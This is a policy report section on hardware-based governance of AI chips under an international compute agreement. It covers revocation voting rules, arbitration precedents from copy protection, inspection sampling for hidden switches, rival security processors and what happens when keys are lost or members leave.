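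In a compute agreement, consent would speed up the easy cases. An honest state whose chips were affected by a theft would agree to revocation once it had replacements. A guilty state would refuse, but so would an innocent one facing a false accusation, and the alarm would be the same in both cases. Heilman and colleagues accept that technology alone can't decide who is at fault in such a dispute.

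### Notice and arbitration in copy protection

Film studios and electronics companies have a similar conflict over leaked keys. The studios want to revoke them quickly, while the electronics companies don't want their customers' equipment to stop playing films. The systems they use include DTCP, which protects films as they pass between home devices, and AACS, which protects Blu-ray discs.

The DTCP licence limits revocation to a few grounds, such as a key that has been found in more than one device or has been lost, stolen or published. The manufacturer gets notice and can dispute the revocation in arbitration. The states in a compute agreement could copy this fairly directly, with a short list of grounds, notice to the owner and an arbitrator neither side controls.

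Drafters should be more careful about allowing revocation on the order of a court or other competent government authority. An arbitrator working under a private contract can't overrule such an order. For AI chips, a clause allowing this would give the power to revoke back to the state whose law binds the key holder, regardless of the voting rule.

AACS also shows how replacement can go wrong. In 2007 hackers extracted keys from film-playing software for computers. The licensing body revoked those keys in April, and the software makers issued free updates with new keys. In May hackers obtained a key for the next series of discs before their official release. A chip's replacement credential would be just as short-lived if thieves could repeat the theft.

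### A combined design

The following illustrative rules combine these ideas. Their numbers are invented, and no one has proposed or tested the rules as a package.

Nine states share the power to revoke. State A accuses state B of using stolen keys, and both have seats, which leaves seven others.

| Decision | What it takes | If the members do nothing more |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend a credential | A and two of the other seven sign | The suspension lapses after 14 days |
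| Revoke it with the owner's consent | B and two of the other seven sign | The suspension lapses |
| Revoke it on proof that anyone can check | A publishes the proof during the suspension | The revocation becomes permanent when the 14 days end, unless five of the seven object |
| Revoke it on other evidence | Five of the seven sign | The suspension lapses |
| Stop B's chips by refusing licences | Six of the nine refuse | The chips keep running, because the members' computers renew licences automatically |

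A suspension affects only credentials, and B isn't in breach of the agreement just because it can't account for its suspended chips. A public log records every decision, the states that signed it and the type of evidence, and each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before. After a suspension lapses, nobody can suspend the same chips again within 90 days without new proof. A hostile group could therefore keep them suspended for at most 14 days in every 104, or about 13% of the time.

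The best proof that someone has stolen a chip's key is a signature made with it. The council writes a new sentence that a genuine chip would never sign and asks A to return it signed with that key. If the council sent a random number instead, A could pass it to the real chip in an ordinary attestation request and return the chip's answer as its own. Anyone can check the signature, and A doesn't have to reveal who gave it the key.

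B can appeal to arbitrators. The appeal doesn't delay a revocation, because a guilty state would otherwise appeal just to gain time. If B wins, the council restores the credential and records the correction in the log.

### A real theft from an honest state

Suppose criminals steal the intermediate key that certifies 50,000 of B's chips. The vendor finds out on day 0 and warns everyone. On day 1 three states suspend the intermediate certificate. By day 2 every relying party that checks the list daily has stopped accepting it, but the chips keep working.

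The vendor and the inspectors then compare the chips with the factory records and certify 5,000 a day under a new key, finishing on day 12. B has lost nothing it needs, so it consents, and the old certificate is permanently revoked before the suspension lapses on day 15. The thieves never had the chips' own secret keys, so the inspectors can still accept the work receipts that the chips signed in the meantime.

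The inspectors have little time to spare. If they could certify only 2,500 chips a day, they would need 20 days, and the stolen key would become valid again before they finished. To prevent that, B would have to agree to a longer suspension, as an honest state presumably would.

### A false accusation

Now suppose nobody has stolen anything, but A wants to embarrass B before a trade summit. A claims an informant told it that keys were stolen, and two of its allies sign a suspension of 20,000 chips. By day 2, inspectors are rejecting reports from those chips.

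B can't stop this, but the damage is limited. Its chips keep running, the log shows which three states were responsible, and B can invite inspectors to look at the hardware. A can't produce a signature made with any of the keys, so it needs five of the other seven states to agree to a permanent revocation, and it has only two. On day 15 the suspension lapses without B having to win a vote. The members could then suspend A's right to make accusations, as the nuclear test ban treaty allows for abusive inspection requests.

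B has still lost two weeks of proof. If the summit took place on day 10, A may have got what it wanted.

### A veto by the guilty state

In the last case, B really has extracted 2,000 keys from its own chips and is using those chips for a banned training run. A's spies copy all 2,000 keys. Three states sign a suspension on day 1, and A signs the council's sentence with each key.

B can't vote, but three of the other seven states are its friends. If revocation always needed five of the seven votes, those three could block it. Because A has proof, blocking it instead takes five objections, so B's friends need two more states to join them. No two states do, and the revocation becomes permanent on day 15. B has been able to use the keys for only about two days since their discovery, or 4,000 chip-days. If its friends had blocked the decision for a month, the total would have been 62,000.

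B's chips keep running. Their licences lapse only if six of the nine states refuse to renew them, so four signatures are enough for renewal, and B and its three friends have four. The revocation has stopped B from passing off the training run as idle time, and everyone now knows that 2,000 chips are unaccounted for, but B can finish the run. With only two friends, B would have three signatures, and its chips would stop when their licences ran out.

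### Where the design fails

These rules don't work for an agreement between two states, because they depend on seven other states to judge an accusation. A treaty between only the United States and China would have none. The two could invite other states to decide, but both would then have to accept that those states could outvote them.

The seven also have to be reasonably independent. If five of them belong to A's alliance, they can revoke B's credentials whatever the evidence. With A, they also make up the six refusals needed to stop B's chips.

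The proof can also mislead, because a signature shows that A has the key but not how A got it. If the vendor's home state secretly kept copies of the keys when the chips were made, it could "prove" at any time that any chip's key had been stolen. Revoking those credentials would still be correct, since someone who shouldn't have the keys has them, but the accuser would be the one who stole them. B could argue this on appeal but would probably have no way to show it.

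Other kinds of cheating leave no such proof. If B tampered with a chip so that it signed false reports while its key stayed inside, A would have no key with which to sign the council's sentence, and would need an inspection or five votes. If A's spies copied only 40 of the 2,000 keys, A would have the same problem with the other 1,960. Those credentials would become valid again on day 15 unless the pattern persuaded five states.

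The 90-day limit on repeated suspensions gives a cheating state another way to avoid suspension. B could ask a friendly state to accuse it falsely and let the suspension lapse. Nobody could then suspend those chips on suspicion alone for the next 90 days. Removing the limit would prevent this, but A and two allies could then renew a false suspension every two weeks indefinitely.

Finally, the losing side can refuse to recognise the result, as Russia and China did over Iran. B's supporters could declare the revocation void and keep accepting B's reports, and the log would show only that the vote had followed the rules.

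## How could a state check that nobody else can still disable its chips?

A state can check who controls the keys it knows about and inspect a simple security processor quite thoroughly, but it can't prove that a modern AI chip contains no hidden switch. At most, it can make it hard for anyone to put such switches in many chips undetected.

An agreement might give a council of states the sole right to revoke credentials, but the council's voting rules don't help if the vendor keeps keys that let it get around them.

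The vendor could still stop a chip or replace the council's public key if it had the firmware-signing key, because an owner whose firmware is about to expire has to install an update. A copy of the root key wouldn't let the vendor stop a chip, but would let it discredit genuine chips with any relying party that still accepted revocation lists signed under that root.

If the chips accept an undisclosed second public key for licences, whoever holds the matching secret key can license chips that the council has refused. This doesn't stop anyone else's chips, but it lets the holder avoid a control that still applies to everyone else.

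### Routes that joint signing would miss

Requiring several states to sign together covers some of the ways to disable a chip, but not all of them.

| Route | Effect on the chip | Would joint signing help? |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor signs harmful firmware | Whatever the new code does, once the owner installs it | Yes, if the chip accepts only jointly signed firmware |
| The licence holder refuses to renew | It stops when its licence runs out | Yes, but enough refusals will still stop it |
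| A licence requires a firmware version that the owner can't get | It stops | Only if the same group controls both |
| The vendor withholds a security update | An ordinary chip runs on with a known flaw; one with expiring firmware stops | Partly: the signers can extend the old version but can't repair it |
| The maker of another component signs harmful firmware for it | The chip may lose its network connection or its power management | Only if that component also requires joint signatures |
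| A landmark server doesn't answer | A location-locked chip stops | No, but several states could each run a landmark |
| A faulty tamper sensor goes off | The enclosure wipes the chip's key or destroys the chip | No |
| Someone triggers a hidden switch in the circuit | Whatever its designer intended | No |
| The vendor withholds spare parts | Broken chips stay broken, and the fleet shrinks over the years | No |

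The third way to disable a chip is to withhold a firmware update. Petrie and Aarne (2025) suggest in *Part II* of the FlexHEG reports that each licence could name the oldest firmware version it will work with, as a precaution against owners keeping outdated rules. But if a licence requires version 12 and the vendor has given the owner only version 11, the chip stops even though a licence was issued and the vendor revoked nothing, so the licence issuer and the vendor can each deny disabling it.

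Withheld security updates are the hardest to deal with by treaty. Suppose researchers publish a way to extract keys from a certain chip. The vendor repairs the flaw for its American customers but tells its Chinese customers that their update needs an export licence. The Chinese chips keep running, but foreign inspectors have good reason to doubt the chips' reports. The council can't sign a repair until someone writes it, but it could require the vendor to deposit its source code and tools with a third party in advance. Other engineers could then write the repair, though they would need time to learn the design.

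### Did anyone keep a copy of the key?

If the vendor generated the council's key and then handed it over, no inspection could show that the vendor hadn't kept a copy. The members would have to make a new key themselves, with witnesses from each state. For chips with the public key built into the circuit, they would have to do this before production began.

Witnesses can see who enters the room and which machines they use, but not whether a machine's random numbers are unpredictable. *Part III* of the same series (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) mentions the suspicion that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, including Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating random numbers. A key made with a rigged method would look normal, but whoever rigged the method might be able to work out the key's secret half.

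Distributed key generation gives better protection than watching the key being generated. In the earlier three-state example, the joint secret was 2 + 4 + 1, with one number from each state. Someone who could predict the first two numbers would still not know the third. Each state can therefore protect the key by bringing its own computer and source of random numbers, even if it distrusts everyone else's.

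A well-run ceremony shows only how the key was created. As Petrie and Aarne point out, a signature proves that someone signed an update, but proving that nobody signed one would probably take hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds the key. A state should therefore also check what it installs. If the firmware's source code is public and the build process always produces the same file from it, the state's engineers can compile the code themselves and confirm that the result matches the signed file.

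The chips' own keys need a separate check. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring production publish its own table of the chips' public keys. Anyone could compare the tables, which would expose a vendor that had listed nonexistent chips or left out real ones. The tables can't show whether someone copied a chip's secret key at the factory.

### Does the chip match its published design?

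A state also needs to know that its chips accept only the council's key. Petrie's off-switch makes this easier to check in one respect, because the public key is part of the circuit's pattern. All chips made from that pattern should contain the same key, so inspectors who have examined one know what to expect in the others. If the factory instead wrote the key into each chip after manufacture, inspectors would learn only about the chips they examined.

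To examine a chip in this much detail, a laboratory photographs the top layer through a scanning microscope, removes that layer, and repeats the process down to the bottom, which destroys the chip. Harack and colleagues report that there is no known way to image a leading-edge chip without destroying it, since it has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers. There is also no known way to prove that two chips are identical, so a state could take apart dozens of chips, find nothing, and still not be sure about the ones it was using.

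Simpler chips are easier to check, and laboratories can reliably image a single-layer chip with large features. Such a chip is slow, but fast enough to check signatures. A state could therefore insist that any part that can stop its AI chips be simple enough to inspect. FlexHEG's security processor might be too complex to meet that requirement, because Petrie and Aarne would like it to have about 1/192 of the computing power of an Nvidia Blackwell GPU so that it can recheck samples of the GPU's work.

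Publishing the processor's design would let any state search it for flaws and compare it with images of randomly chosen chips. Designing the processor would take an estimated 10 to 40 person-years, which a government could easily fund. Another option is an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. Its more uniform structure might make physical changes easier to spot. Its owner can also rearrange the logic without changing what it does, so a saboteur at the factory wouldn't know where to put a hidden flaw.

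Inspecting the security processor would not rule out a hidden way to disable the AI chip from within the chip itself. Nvidia reportedly puts 10 to 40 small processors in each GPU, and some of these run a system with full access to the GPU. In one FlexHEG design, all data and instructions for the AI chip pass through the security processor, which could block a shutdown command if it recognised one. But it might miss a command disguised as ordinary data, and a timer hidden in the AI chip could shut the chip down without any command.

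Petrie's off-switch is harder to inspect than a separate processor because its thousands of blocks are inside the AI chip. He recommends several different block designs, so that an attacker who found a flaw in one couldn't use it against the rest. But inspectors would have to check each design, and he acknowledges that flaws in the blocks could stop legitimate use.

### How many chips would inspectors have to examine?

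Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing about one finished device in 1,000 and imaging at least some of those. If inspectors examine a random share p of all chips, their chance of examining at least one of n altered chips is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the same formula used earlier for tampered chips.

If 1 in 1,000 chips has been altered (p = 1/1,000) and inspectors examine a random sample of 1,000 (n = 1,000), they have a 37% chance of missing every altered chip and a 63% chance of examining at least one. Aarne and Petrie correctly give 63% as the chance of catching the attacker, but their footnote wrongly describes 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ as the probability that the sample contains no altered chips. That probability is (1 − p)ⁿ.

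Inspectors might also examine an altered chip and notice nothing. If they recognise an alteration only half the time, the effect is the same as examining half as many chips. The table applies this to a fleet of 100,000:

| Altered chips | Share of the fleet | Caught if inspectors examine 100 chips | Caught if they examine 100 but recognise only half of the alterations | Caught if they examine 300 chips |
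|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 10% | 5% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 63% | 39% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 10% | Over 99.9% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

Random inspection suits this problem because hidden switches do more harm the more chips have them. In a fleet of 100,000 chips, an enemy who altered 100 would probably go undetected but could disable only 0.1% of the fleet, while one who altered 10,000 could disable 10% but would almost certainly be caught. Harack and colleagues agree that random inspection can be useful when an attacker has to alter a lot of hardware. It doesn't work when one altered chip is enough, for example to steal data from inside a protected cluster.

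Inspectors also need to understand the chip's design as well as sample chips. If the designer put a disabling switch in the original plans, every chip would have it, and inspectors could examine hundreds without recognising it.

An enemy would also have to get the altered chips to the right country. Aarne and Petrie suggest giving each customer a random selection of chips. If a state bought a tenth of the output, an enemy who wanted 1,000 altered chips to reach it would have to alter about 10,000, which would raise the chance of getting caught from 63% to over 99.9%. The other 9,000 would go to other customers, possibly including the enemy's allies. A state loses this protection if the vendor makes a special model for it, as Nvidia did with the H20.

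### Watching the factory

Good security at the factory would make alterations harder. For the security processors, Aarne and Petrie propose locking the manufacturing machines to the agreed design, so that only a representative of the international body could authorise a different one. Each production line would send its chips to randomly chosen testing centres, in packaging that shows whether anyone has opened it. The members would also invite intelligence agencies to try to smuggle in a flaw, and reward them if they succeeded.

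Harack and colleagues expect strong resistance to foreign oversight of leading-edge chip production. Inspectors might learn trade secrets that keep companies such as TSMC and Nvidia ahead of their competitors, and the companies' home states could see this as both an economic and a military risk. Inspecting an older factory that makes a simple security processor would expose fewer secrets.

None of this helps with chips a state already owns, because nobody can go back and watch their production. Petrie and Aarne estimate that AI chips with built-in FlexHEG hardware would displace older chips in the most advanced AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work. Until then, a state would have to rely largely on chips that nobody had watched being made.

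### Two security processors that must agree

Suppose every device has two security processors, one from each of two rival blocs, and a hidden flaw makes bloc A's processor approve a forbidden training run. Bloc B's processor rejects the run, so the device locks before the run starts. But A could also lock the device on purpose by designing its processor to give a wrong output when it receives a secret signal. B would know that the outputs differed but might not be able to tell sabotage from a broken part.

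Petrie and Aarne, who acknowledge this risk, also describe an arrangement with three processors, which settle disagreements by vote.

| Arrangement | Can one maker get a forbidden action approved? | Can one maker stop the chip? |
|---|---|---|
| One processor | Yes | Yes |
| Two that must agree | No | Yes, either can |
| Three that decide by majority | No | No, but any two can |

Using three processors would also make accidental locking rarer. If each processor had a 1% chance of failing in a given year, about 2% of devices with two processors would lock, but only 0.03% of those with three. A third maker independent of both blocs would be hard to find, however. If that maker relied on a factory in A's territory, A might control two of the three votes.

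Whoever builds the circuit that compares the outputs could also put a switch in it. Aarne and Petrie propose protecting this circuit with an enclosure that both blocs trust, perhaps by placing one bloc's enclosure inside the other's.

They argue that countries outside both blocs could also trust two processors, as long as the blocs didn't collude. This holds for flaws that make a processor approve forbidden actions, but the second processor leaves those countries more exposed to shutdowns, because either bloc could now stop their chips.

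### When one state has freed its own chips

A state that has secretly enabled its own chips to run without signatures could shut down everyone else's by refusing to sign. It might have broken its chips' security or hold an undisclosed licence key, and it could keep requesting signatures as usual until it decided to shut the others down.

Suppose A and B have 100,000 chips each. Every firmware update needs both states' signatures and lasts 90 days, with expiry dates spread evenly. A has secretly freed all its chips and now refuses to sign:

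| Days after A's refusal | A's working chips | B's working chips | A's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 50% |
| 45 | 100,000 | 50,000 | 67% |
| 90 | 100,000 | 0 | 100% |

If A broke an agreement that locks chips, B would need time to unlock its own, unless it had been cheating too. Aarne and Petrie think this could make such an agreement less stable than one that only verifies what chips do. If A breaks a verification agreement, B can respond at once because nothing restricts its chips. In their model of an AI race, simplified as before, a state with a 95% chance of winning by breaking the agreement first would keep to it only if it estimated the risk of catastrophe at about 30% or more.

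If technicians have to open each enclosure to free A's chips, they can free only a few at a time, and inspectors might notice the damage. But a flaw in the firmware could let A free its whole fleet very quickly.

Members could hold drills to find freed chips. Inspectors would pick some of A's chips at random, the signers would withhold their licences, and everyone would see whether the chips stopped. If A had freed 20% of its chips, a test of 20 would have a 99% chance of including at least one freed chip. If it had freed only 2%, the chance would be 33%. A drill wouldn't reveal an undisclosed licence key, because A could choose not to use the key that day. It would also miss any chips in a secret data centre.

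The agreement could also make A's refusal less harmful by requiring fewer signers to extend the old firmware, or by giving each state a key that licenses its own chips. Both options have the drawbacks discussed earlier.

### What if a member leaves or the keys are lost?

If the chips carry only credentials, they keep working when a member leaves or the council dissolves. Nobody can revoke stolen credentials until the remaining members make a new joint key and put its public half into their inspectors' software. Relying parties that require a current revocation list will reject every chip's reports in the meantime.

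Chips that need licences could stop. Suppose renewal takes r of n signatures and m of the holders have left. The number of remaining holders who can then stop the chips by refusing to sign is

- n − m − r + 1

If renewing a licence requires signatures from three of five holders, stopping the chips takes three refusals. After one holder leaves, it takes two, and after a second leaves, any one of the remaining three can stop them. If a third leaves, the remaining two cannot renew a licence.

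The members can avoid this by moving the shares to new holders, but at least three of the existing holders have to cooperate. The members also have to trust departing holders to delete their old shares.

Destroying a share has the same effect as a holder leaving, except that it can't be undone. Designers could therefore make the chips also accept a reserve key, whose shares other people would keep in other places. A reserve licence key doesn't add to the danger of a shutdown, because it can keep chips running but can't stop them. However, it gives thieves and cheating states a second target. A reserve firmware-signing key is riskier, because its holders could sign code that stops the chips.

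If the members agree to end the arrangement, they also need a way to free the chips. With FlexHEG, they could sign a final update that removes the expiry date or names new approvers. With the firmware licences that Petrie proposed in 2024, they could give each chip a final licence for about 2.4 × 10¹⁷ clock cycles, enough for five years at 1.5 billion cycles a second.

Petrie's embedded off-switch doesn't allow a lasting final licence. Its allowance returns to zero whenever the power comes on, so even a huge licence would be lost at the first power cut. The members would have to pass the signing key to a successor or publish it. Publishing it would let anyone license any of the chips forever, including chips the council had stopped because their owner was cheating.

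The treaty should also specify what happens to the chips if the council collapses without agreeing on a successor. If every chip then ran freely, a state that wanted to escape the limits would have a reason to wreck the council. If every chip stopped, a state that had already freed its own chips would have a reason to wreck it.

A baseline ruleset would be a compromise, but any loophole in it might be permanent. A better precaution would be for the treaty to name a successor that holds reserve shares from the start.

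### Could a state build its own chips?

A state that designs and makes its own chips doesn't have to trust a foreign vendor's keys, but it would probably have to accept slower chips, at least at first. Harack and colleagues point out that the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and that TSMC dominates their production. If foreign suppliers stopped servicing a state's chipmaking machines, the state might have to stop making new chips, but the ones it had already made would keep working.

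The change would also take years. If a state replaced a fifth of its fleet each year with its own chips, a foreign shutdown after two years could still stop 60% of the fleet. The state could reduce the danger sooner by using its own chips first for work that must not stop.

The other members would have reason to object, because they couldn't stop the new chips if the state broke the agreement, and the state could refuse to sign licences for everyone else without risking the same in return. They might agree if the state let their inspectors into its factories, but the state would then have to reveal trade secrets of its own.
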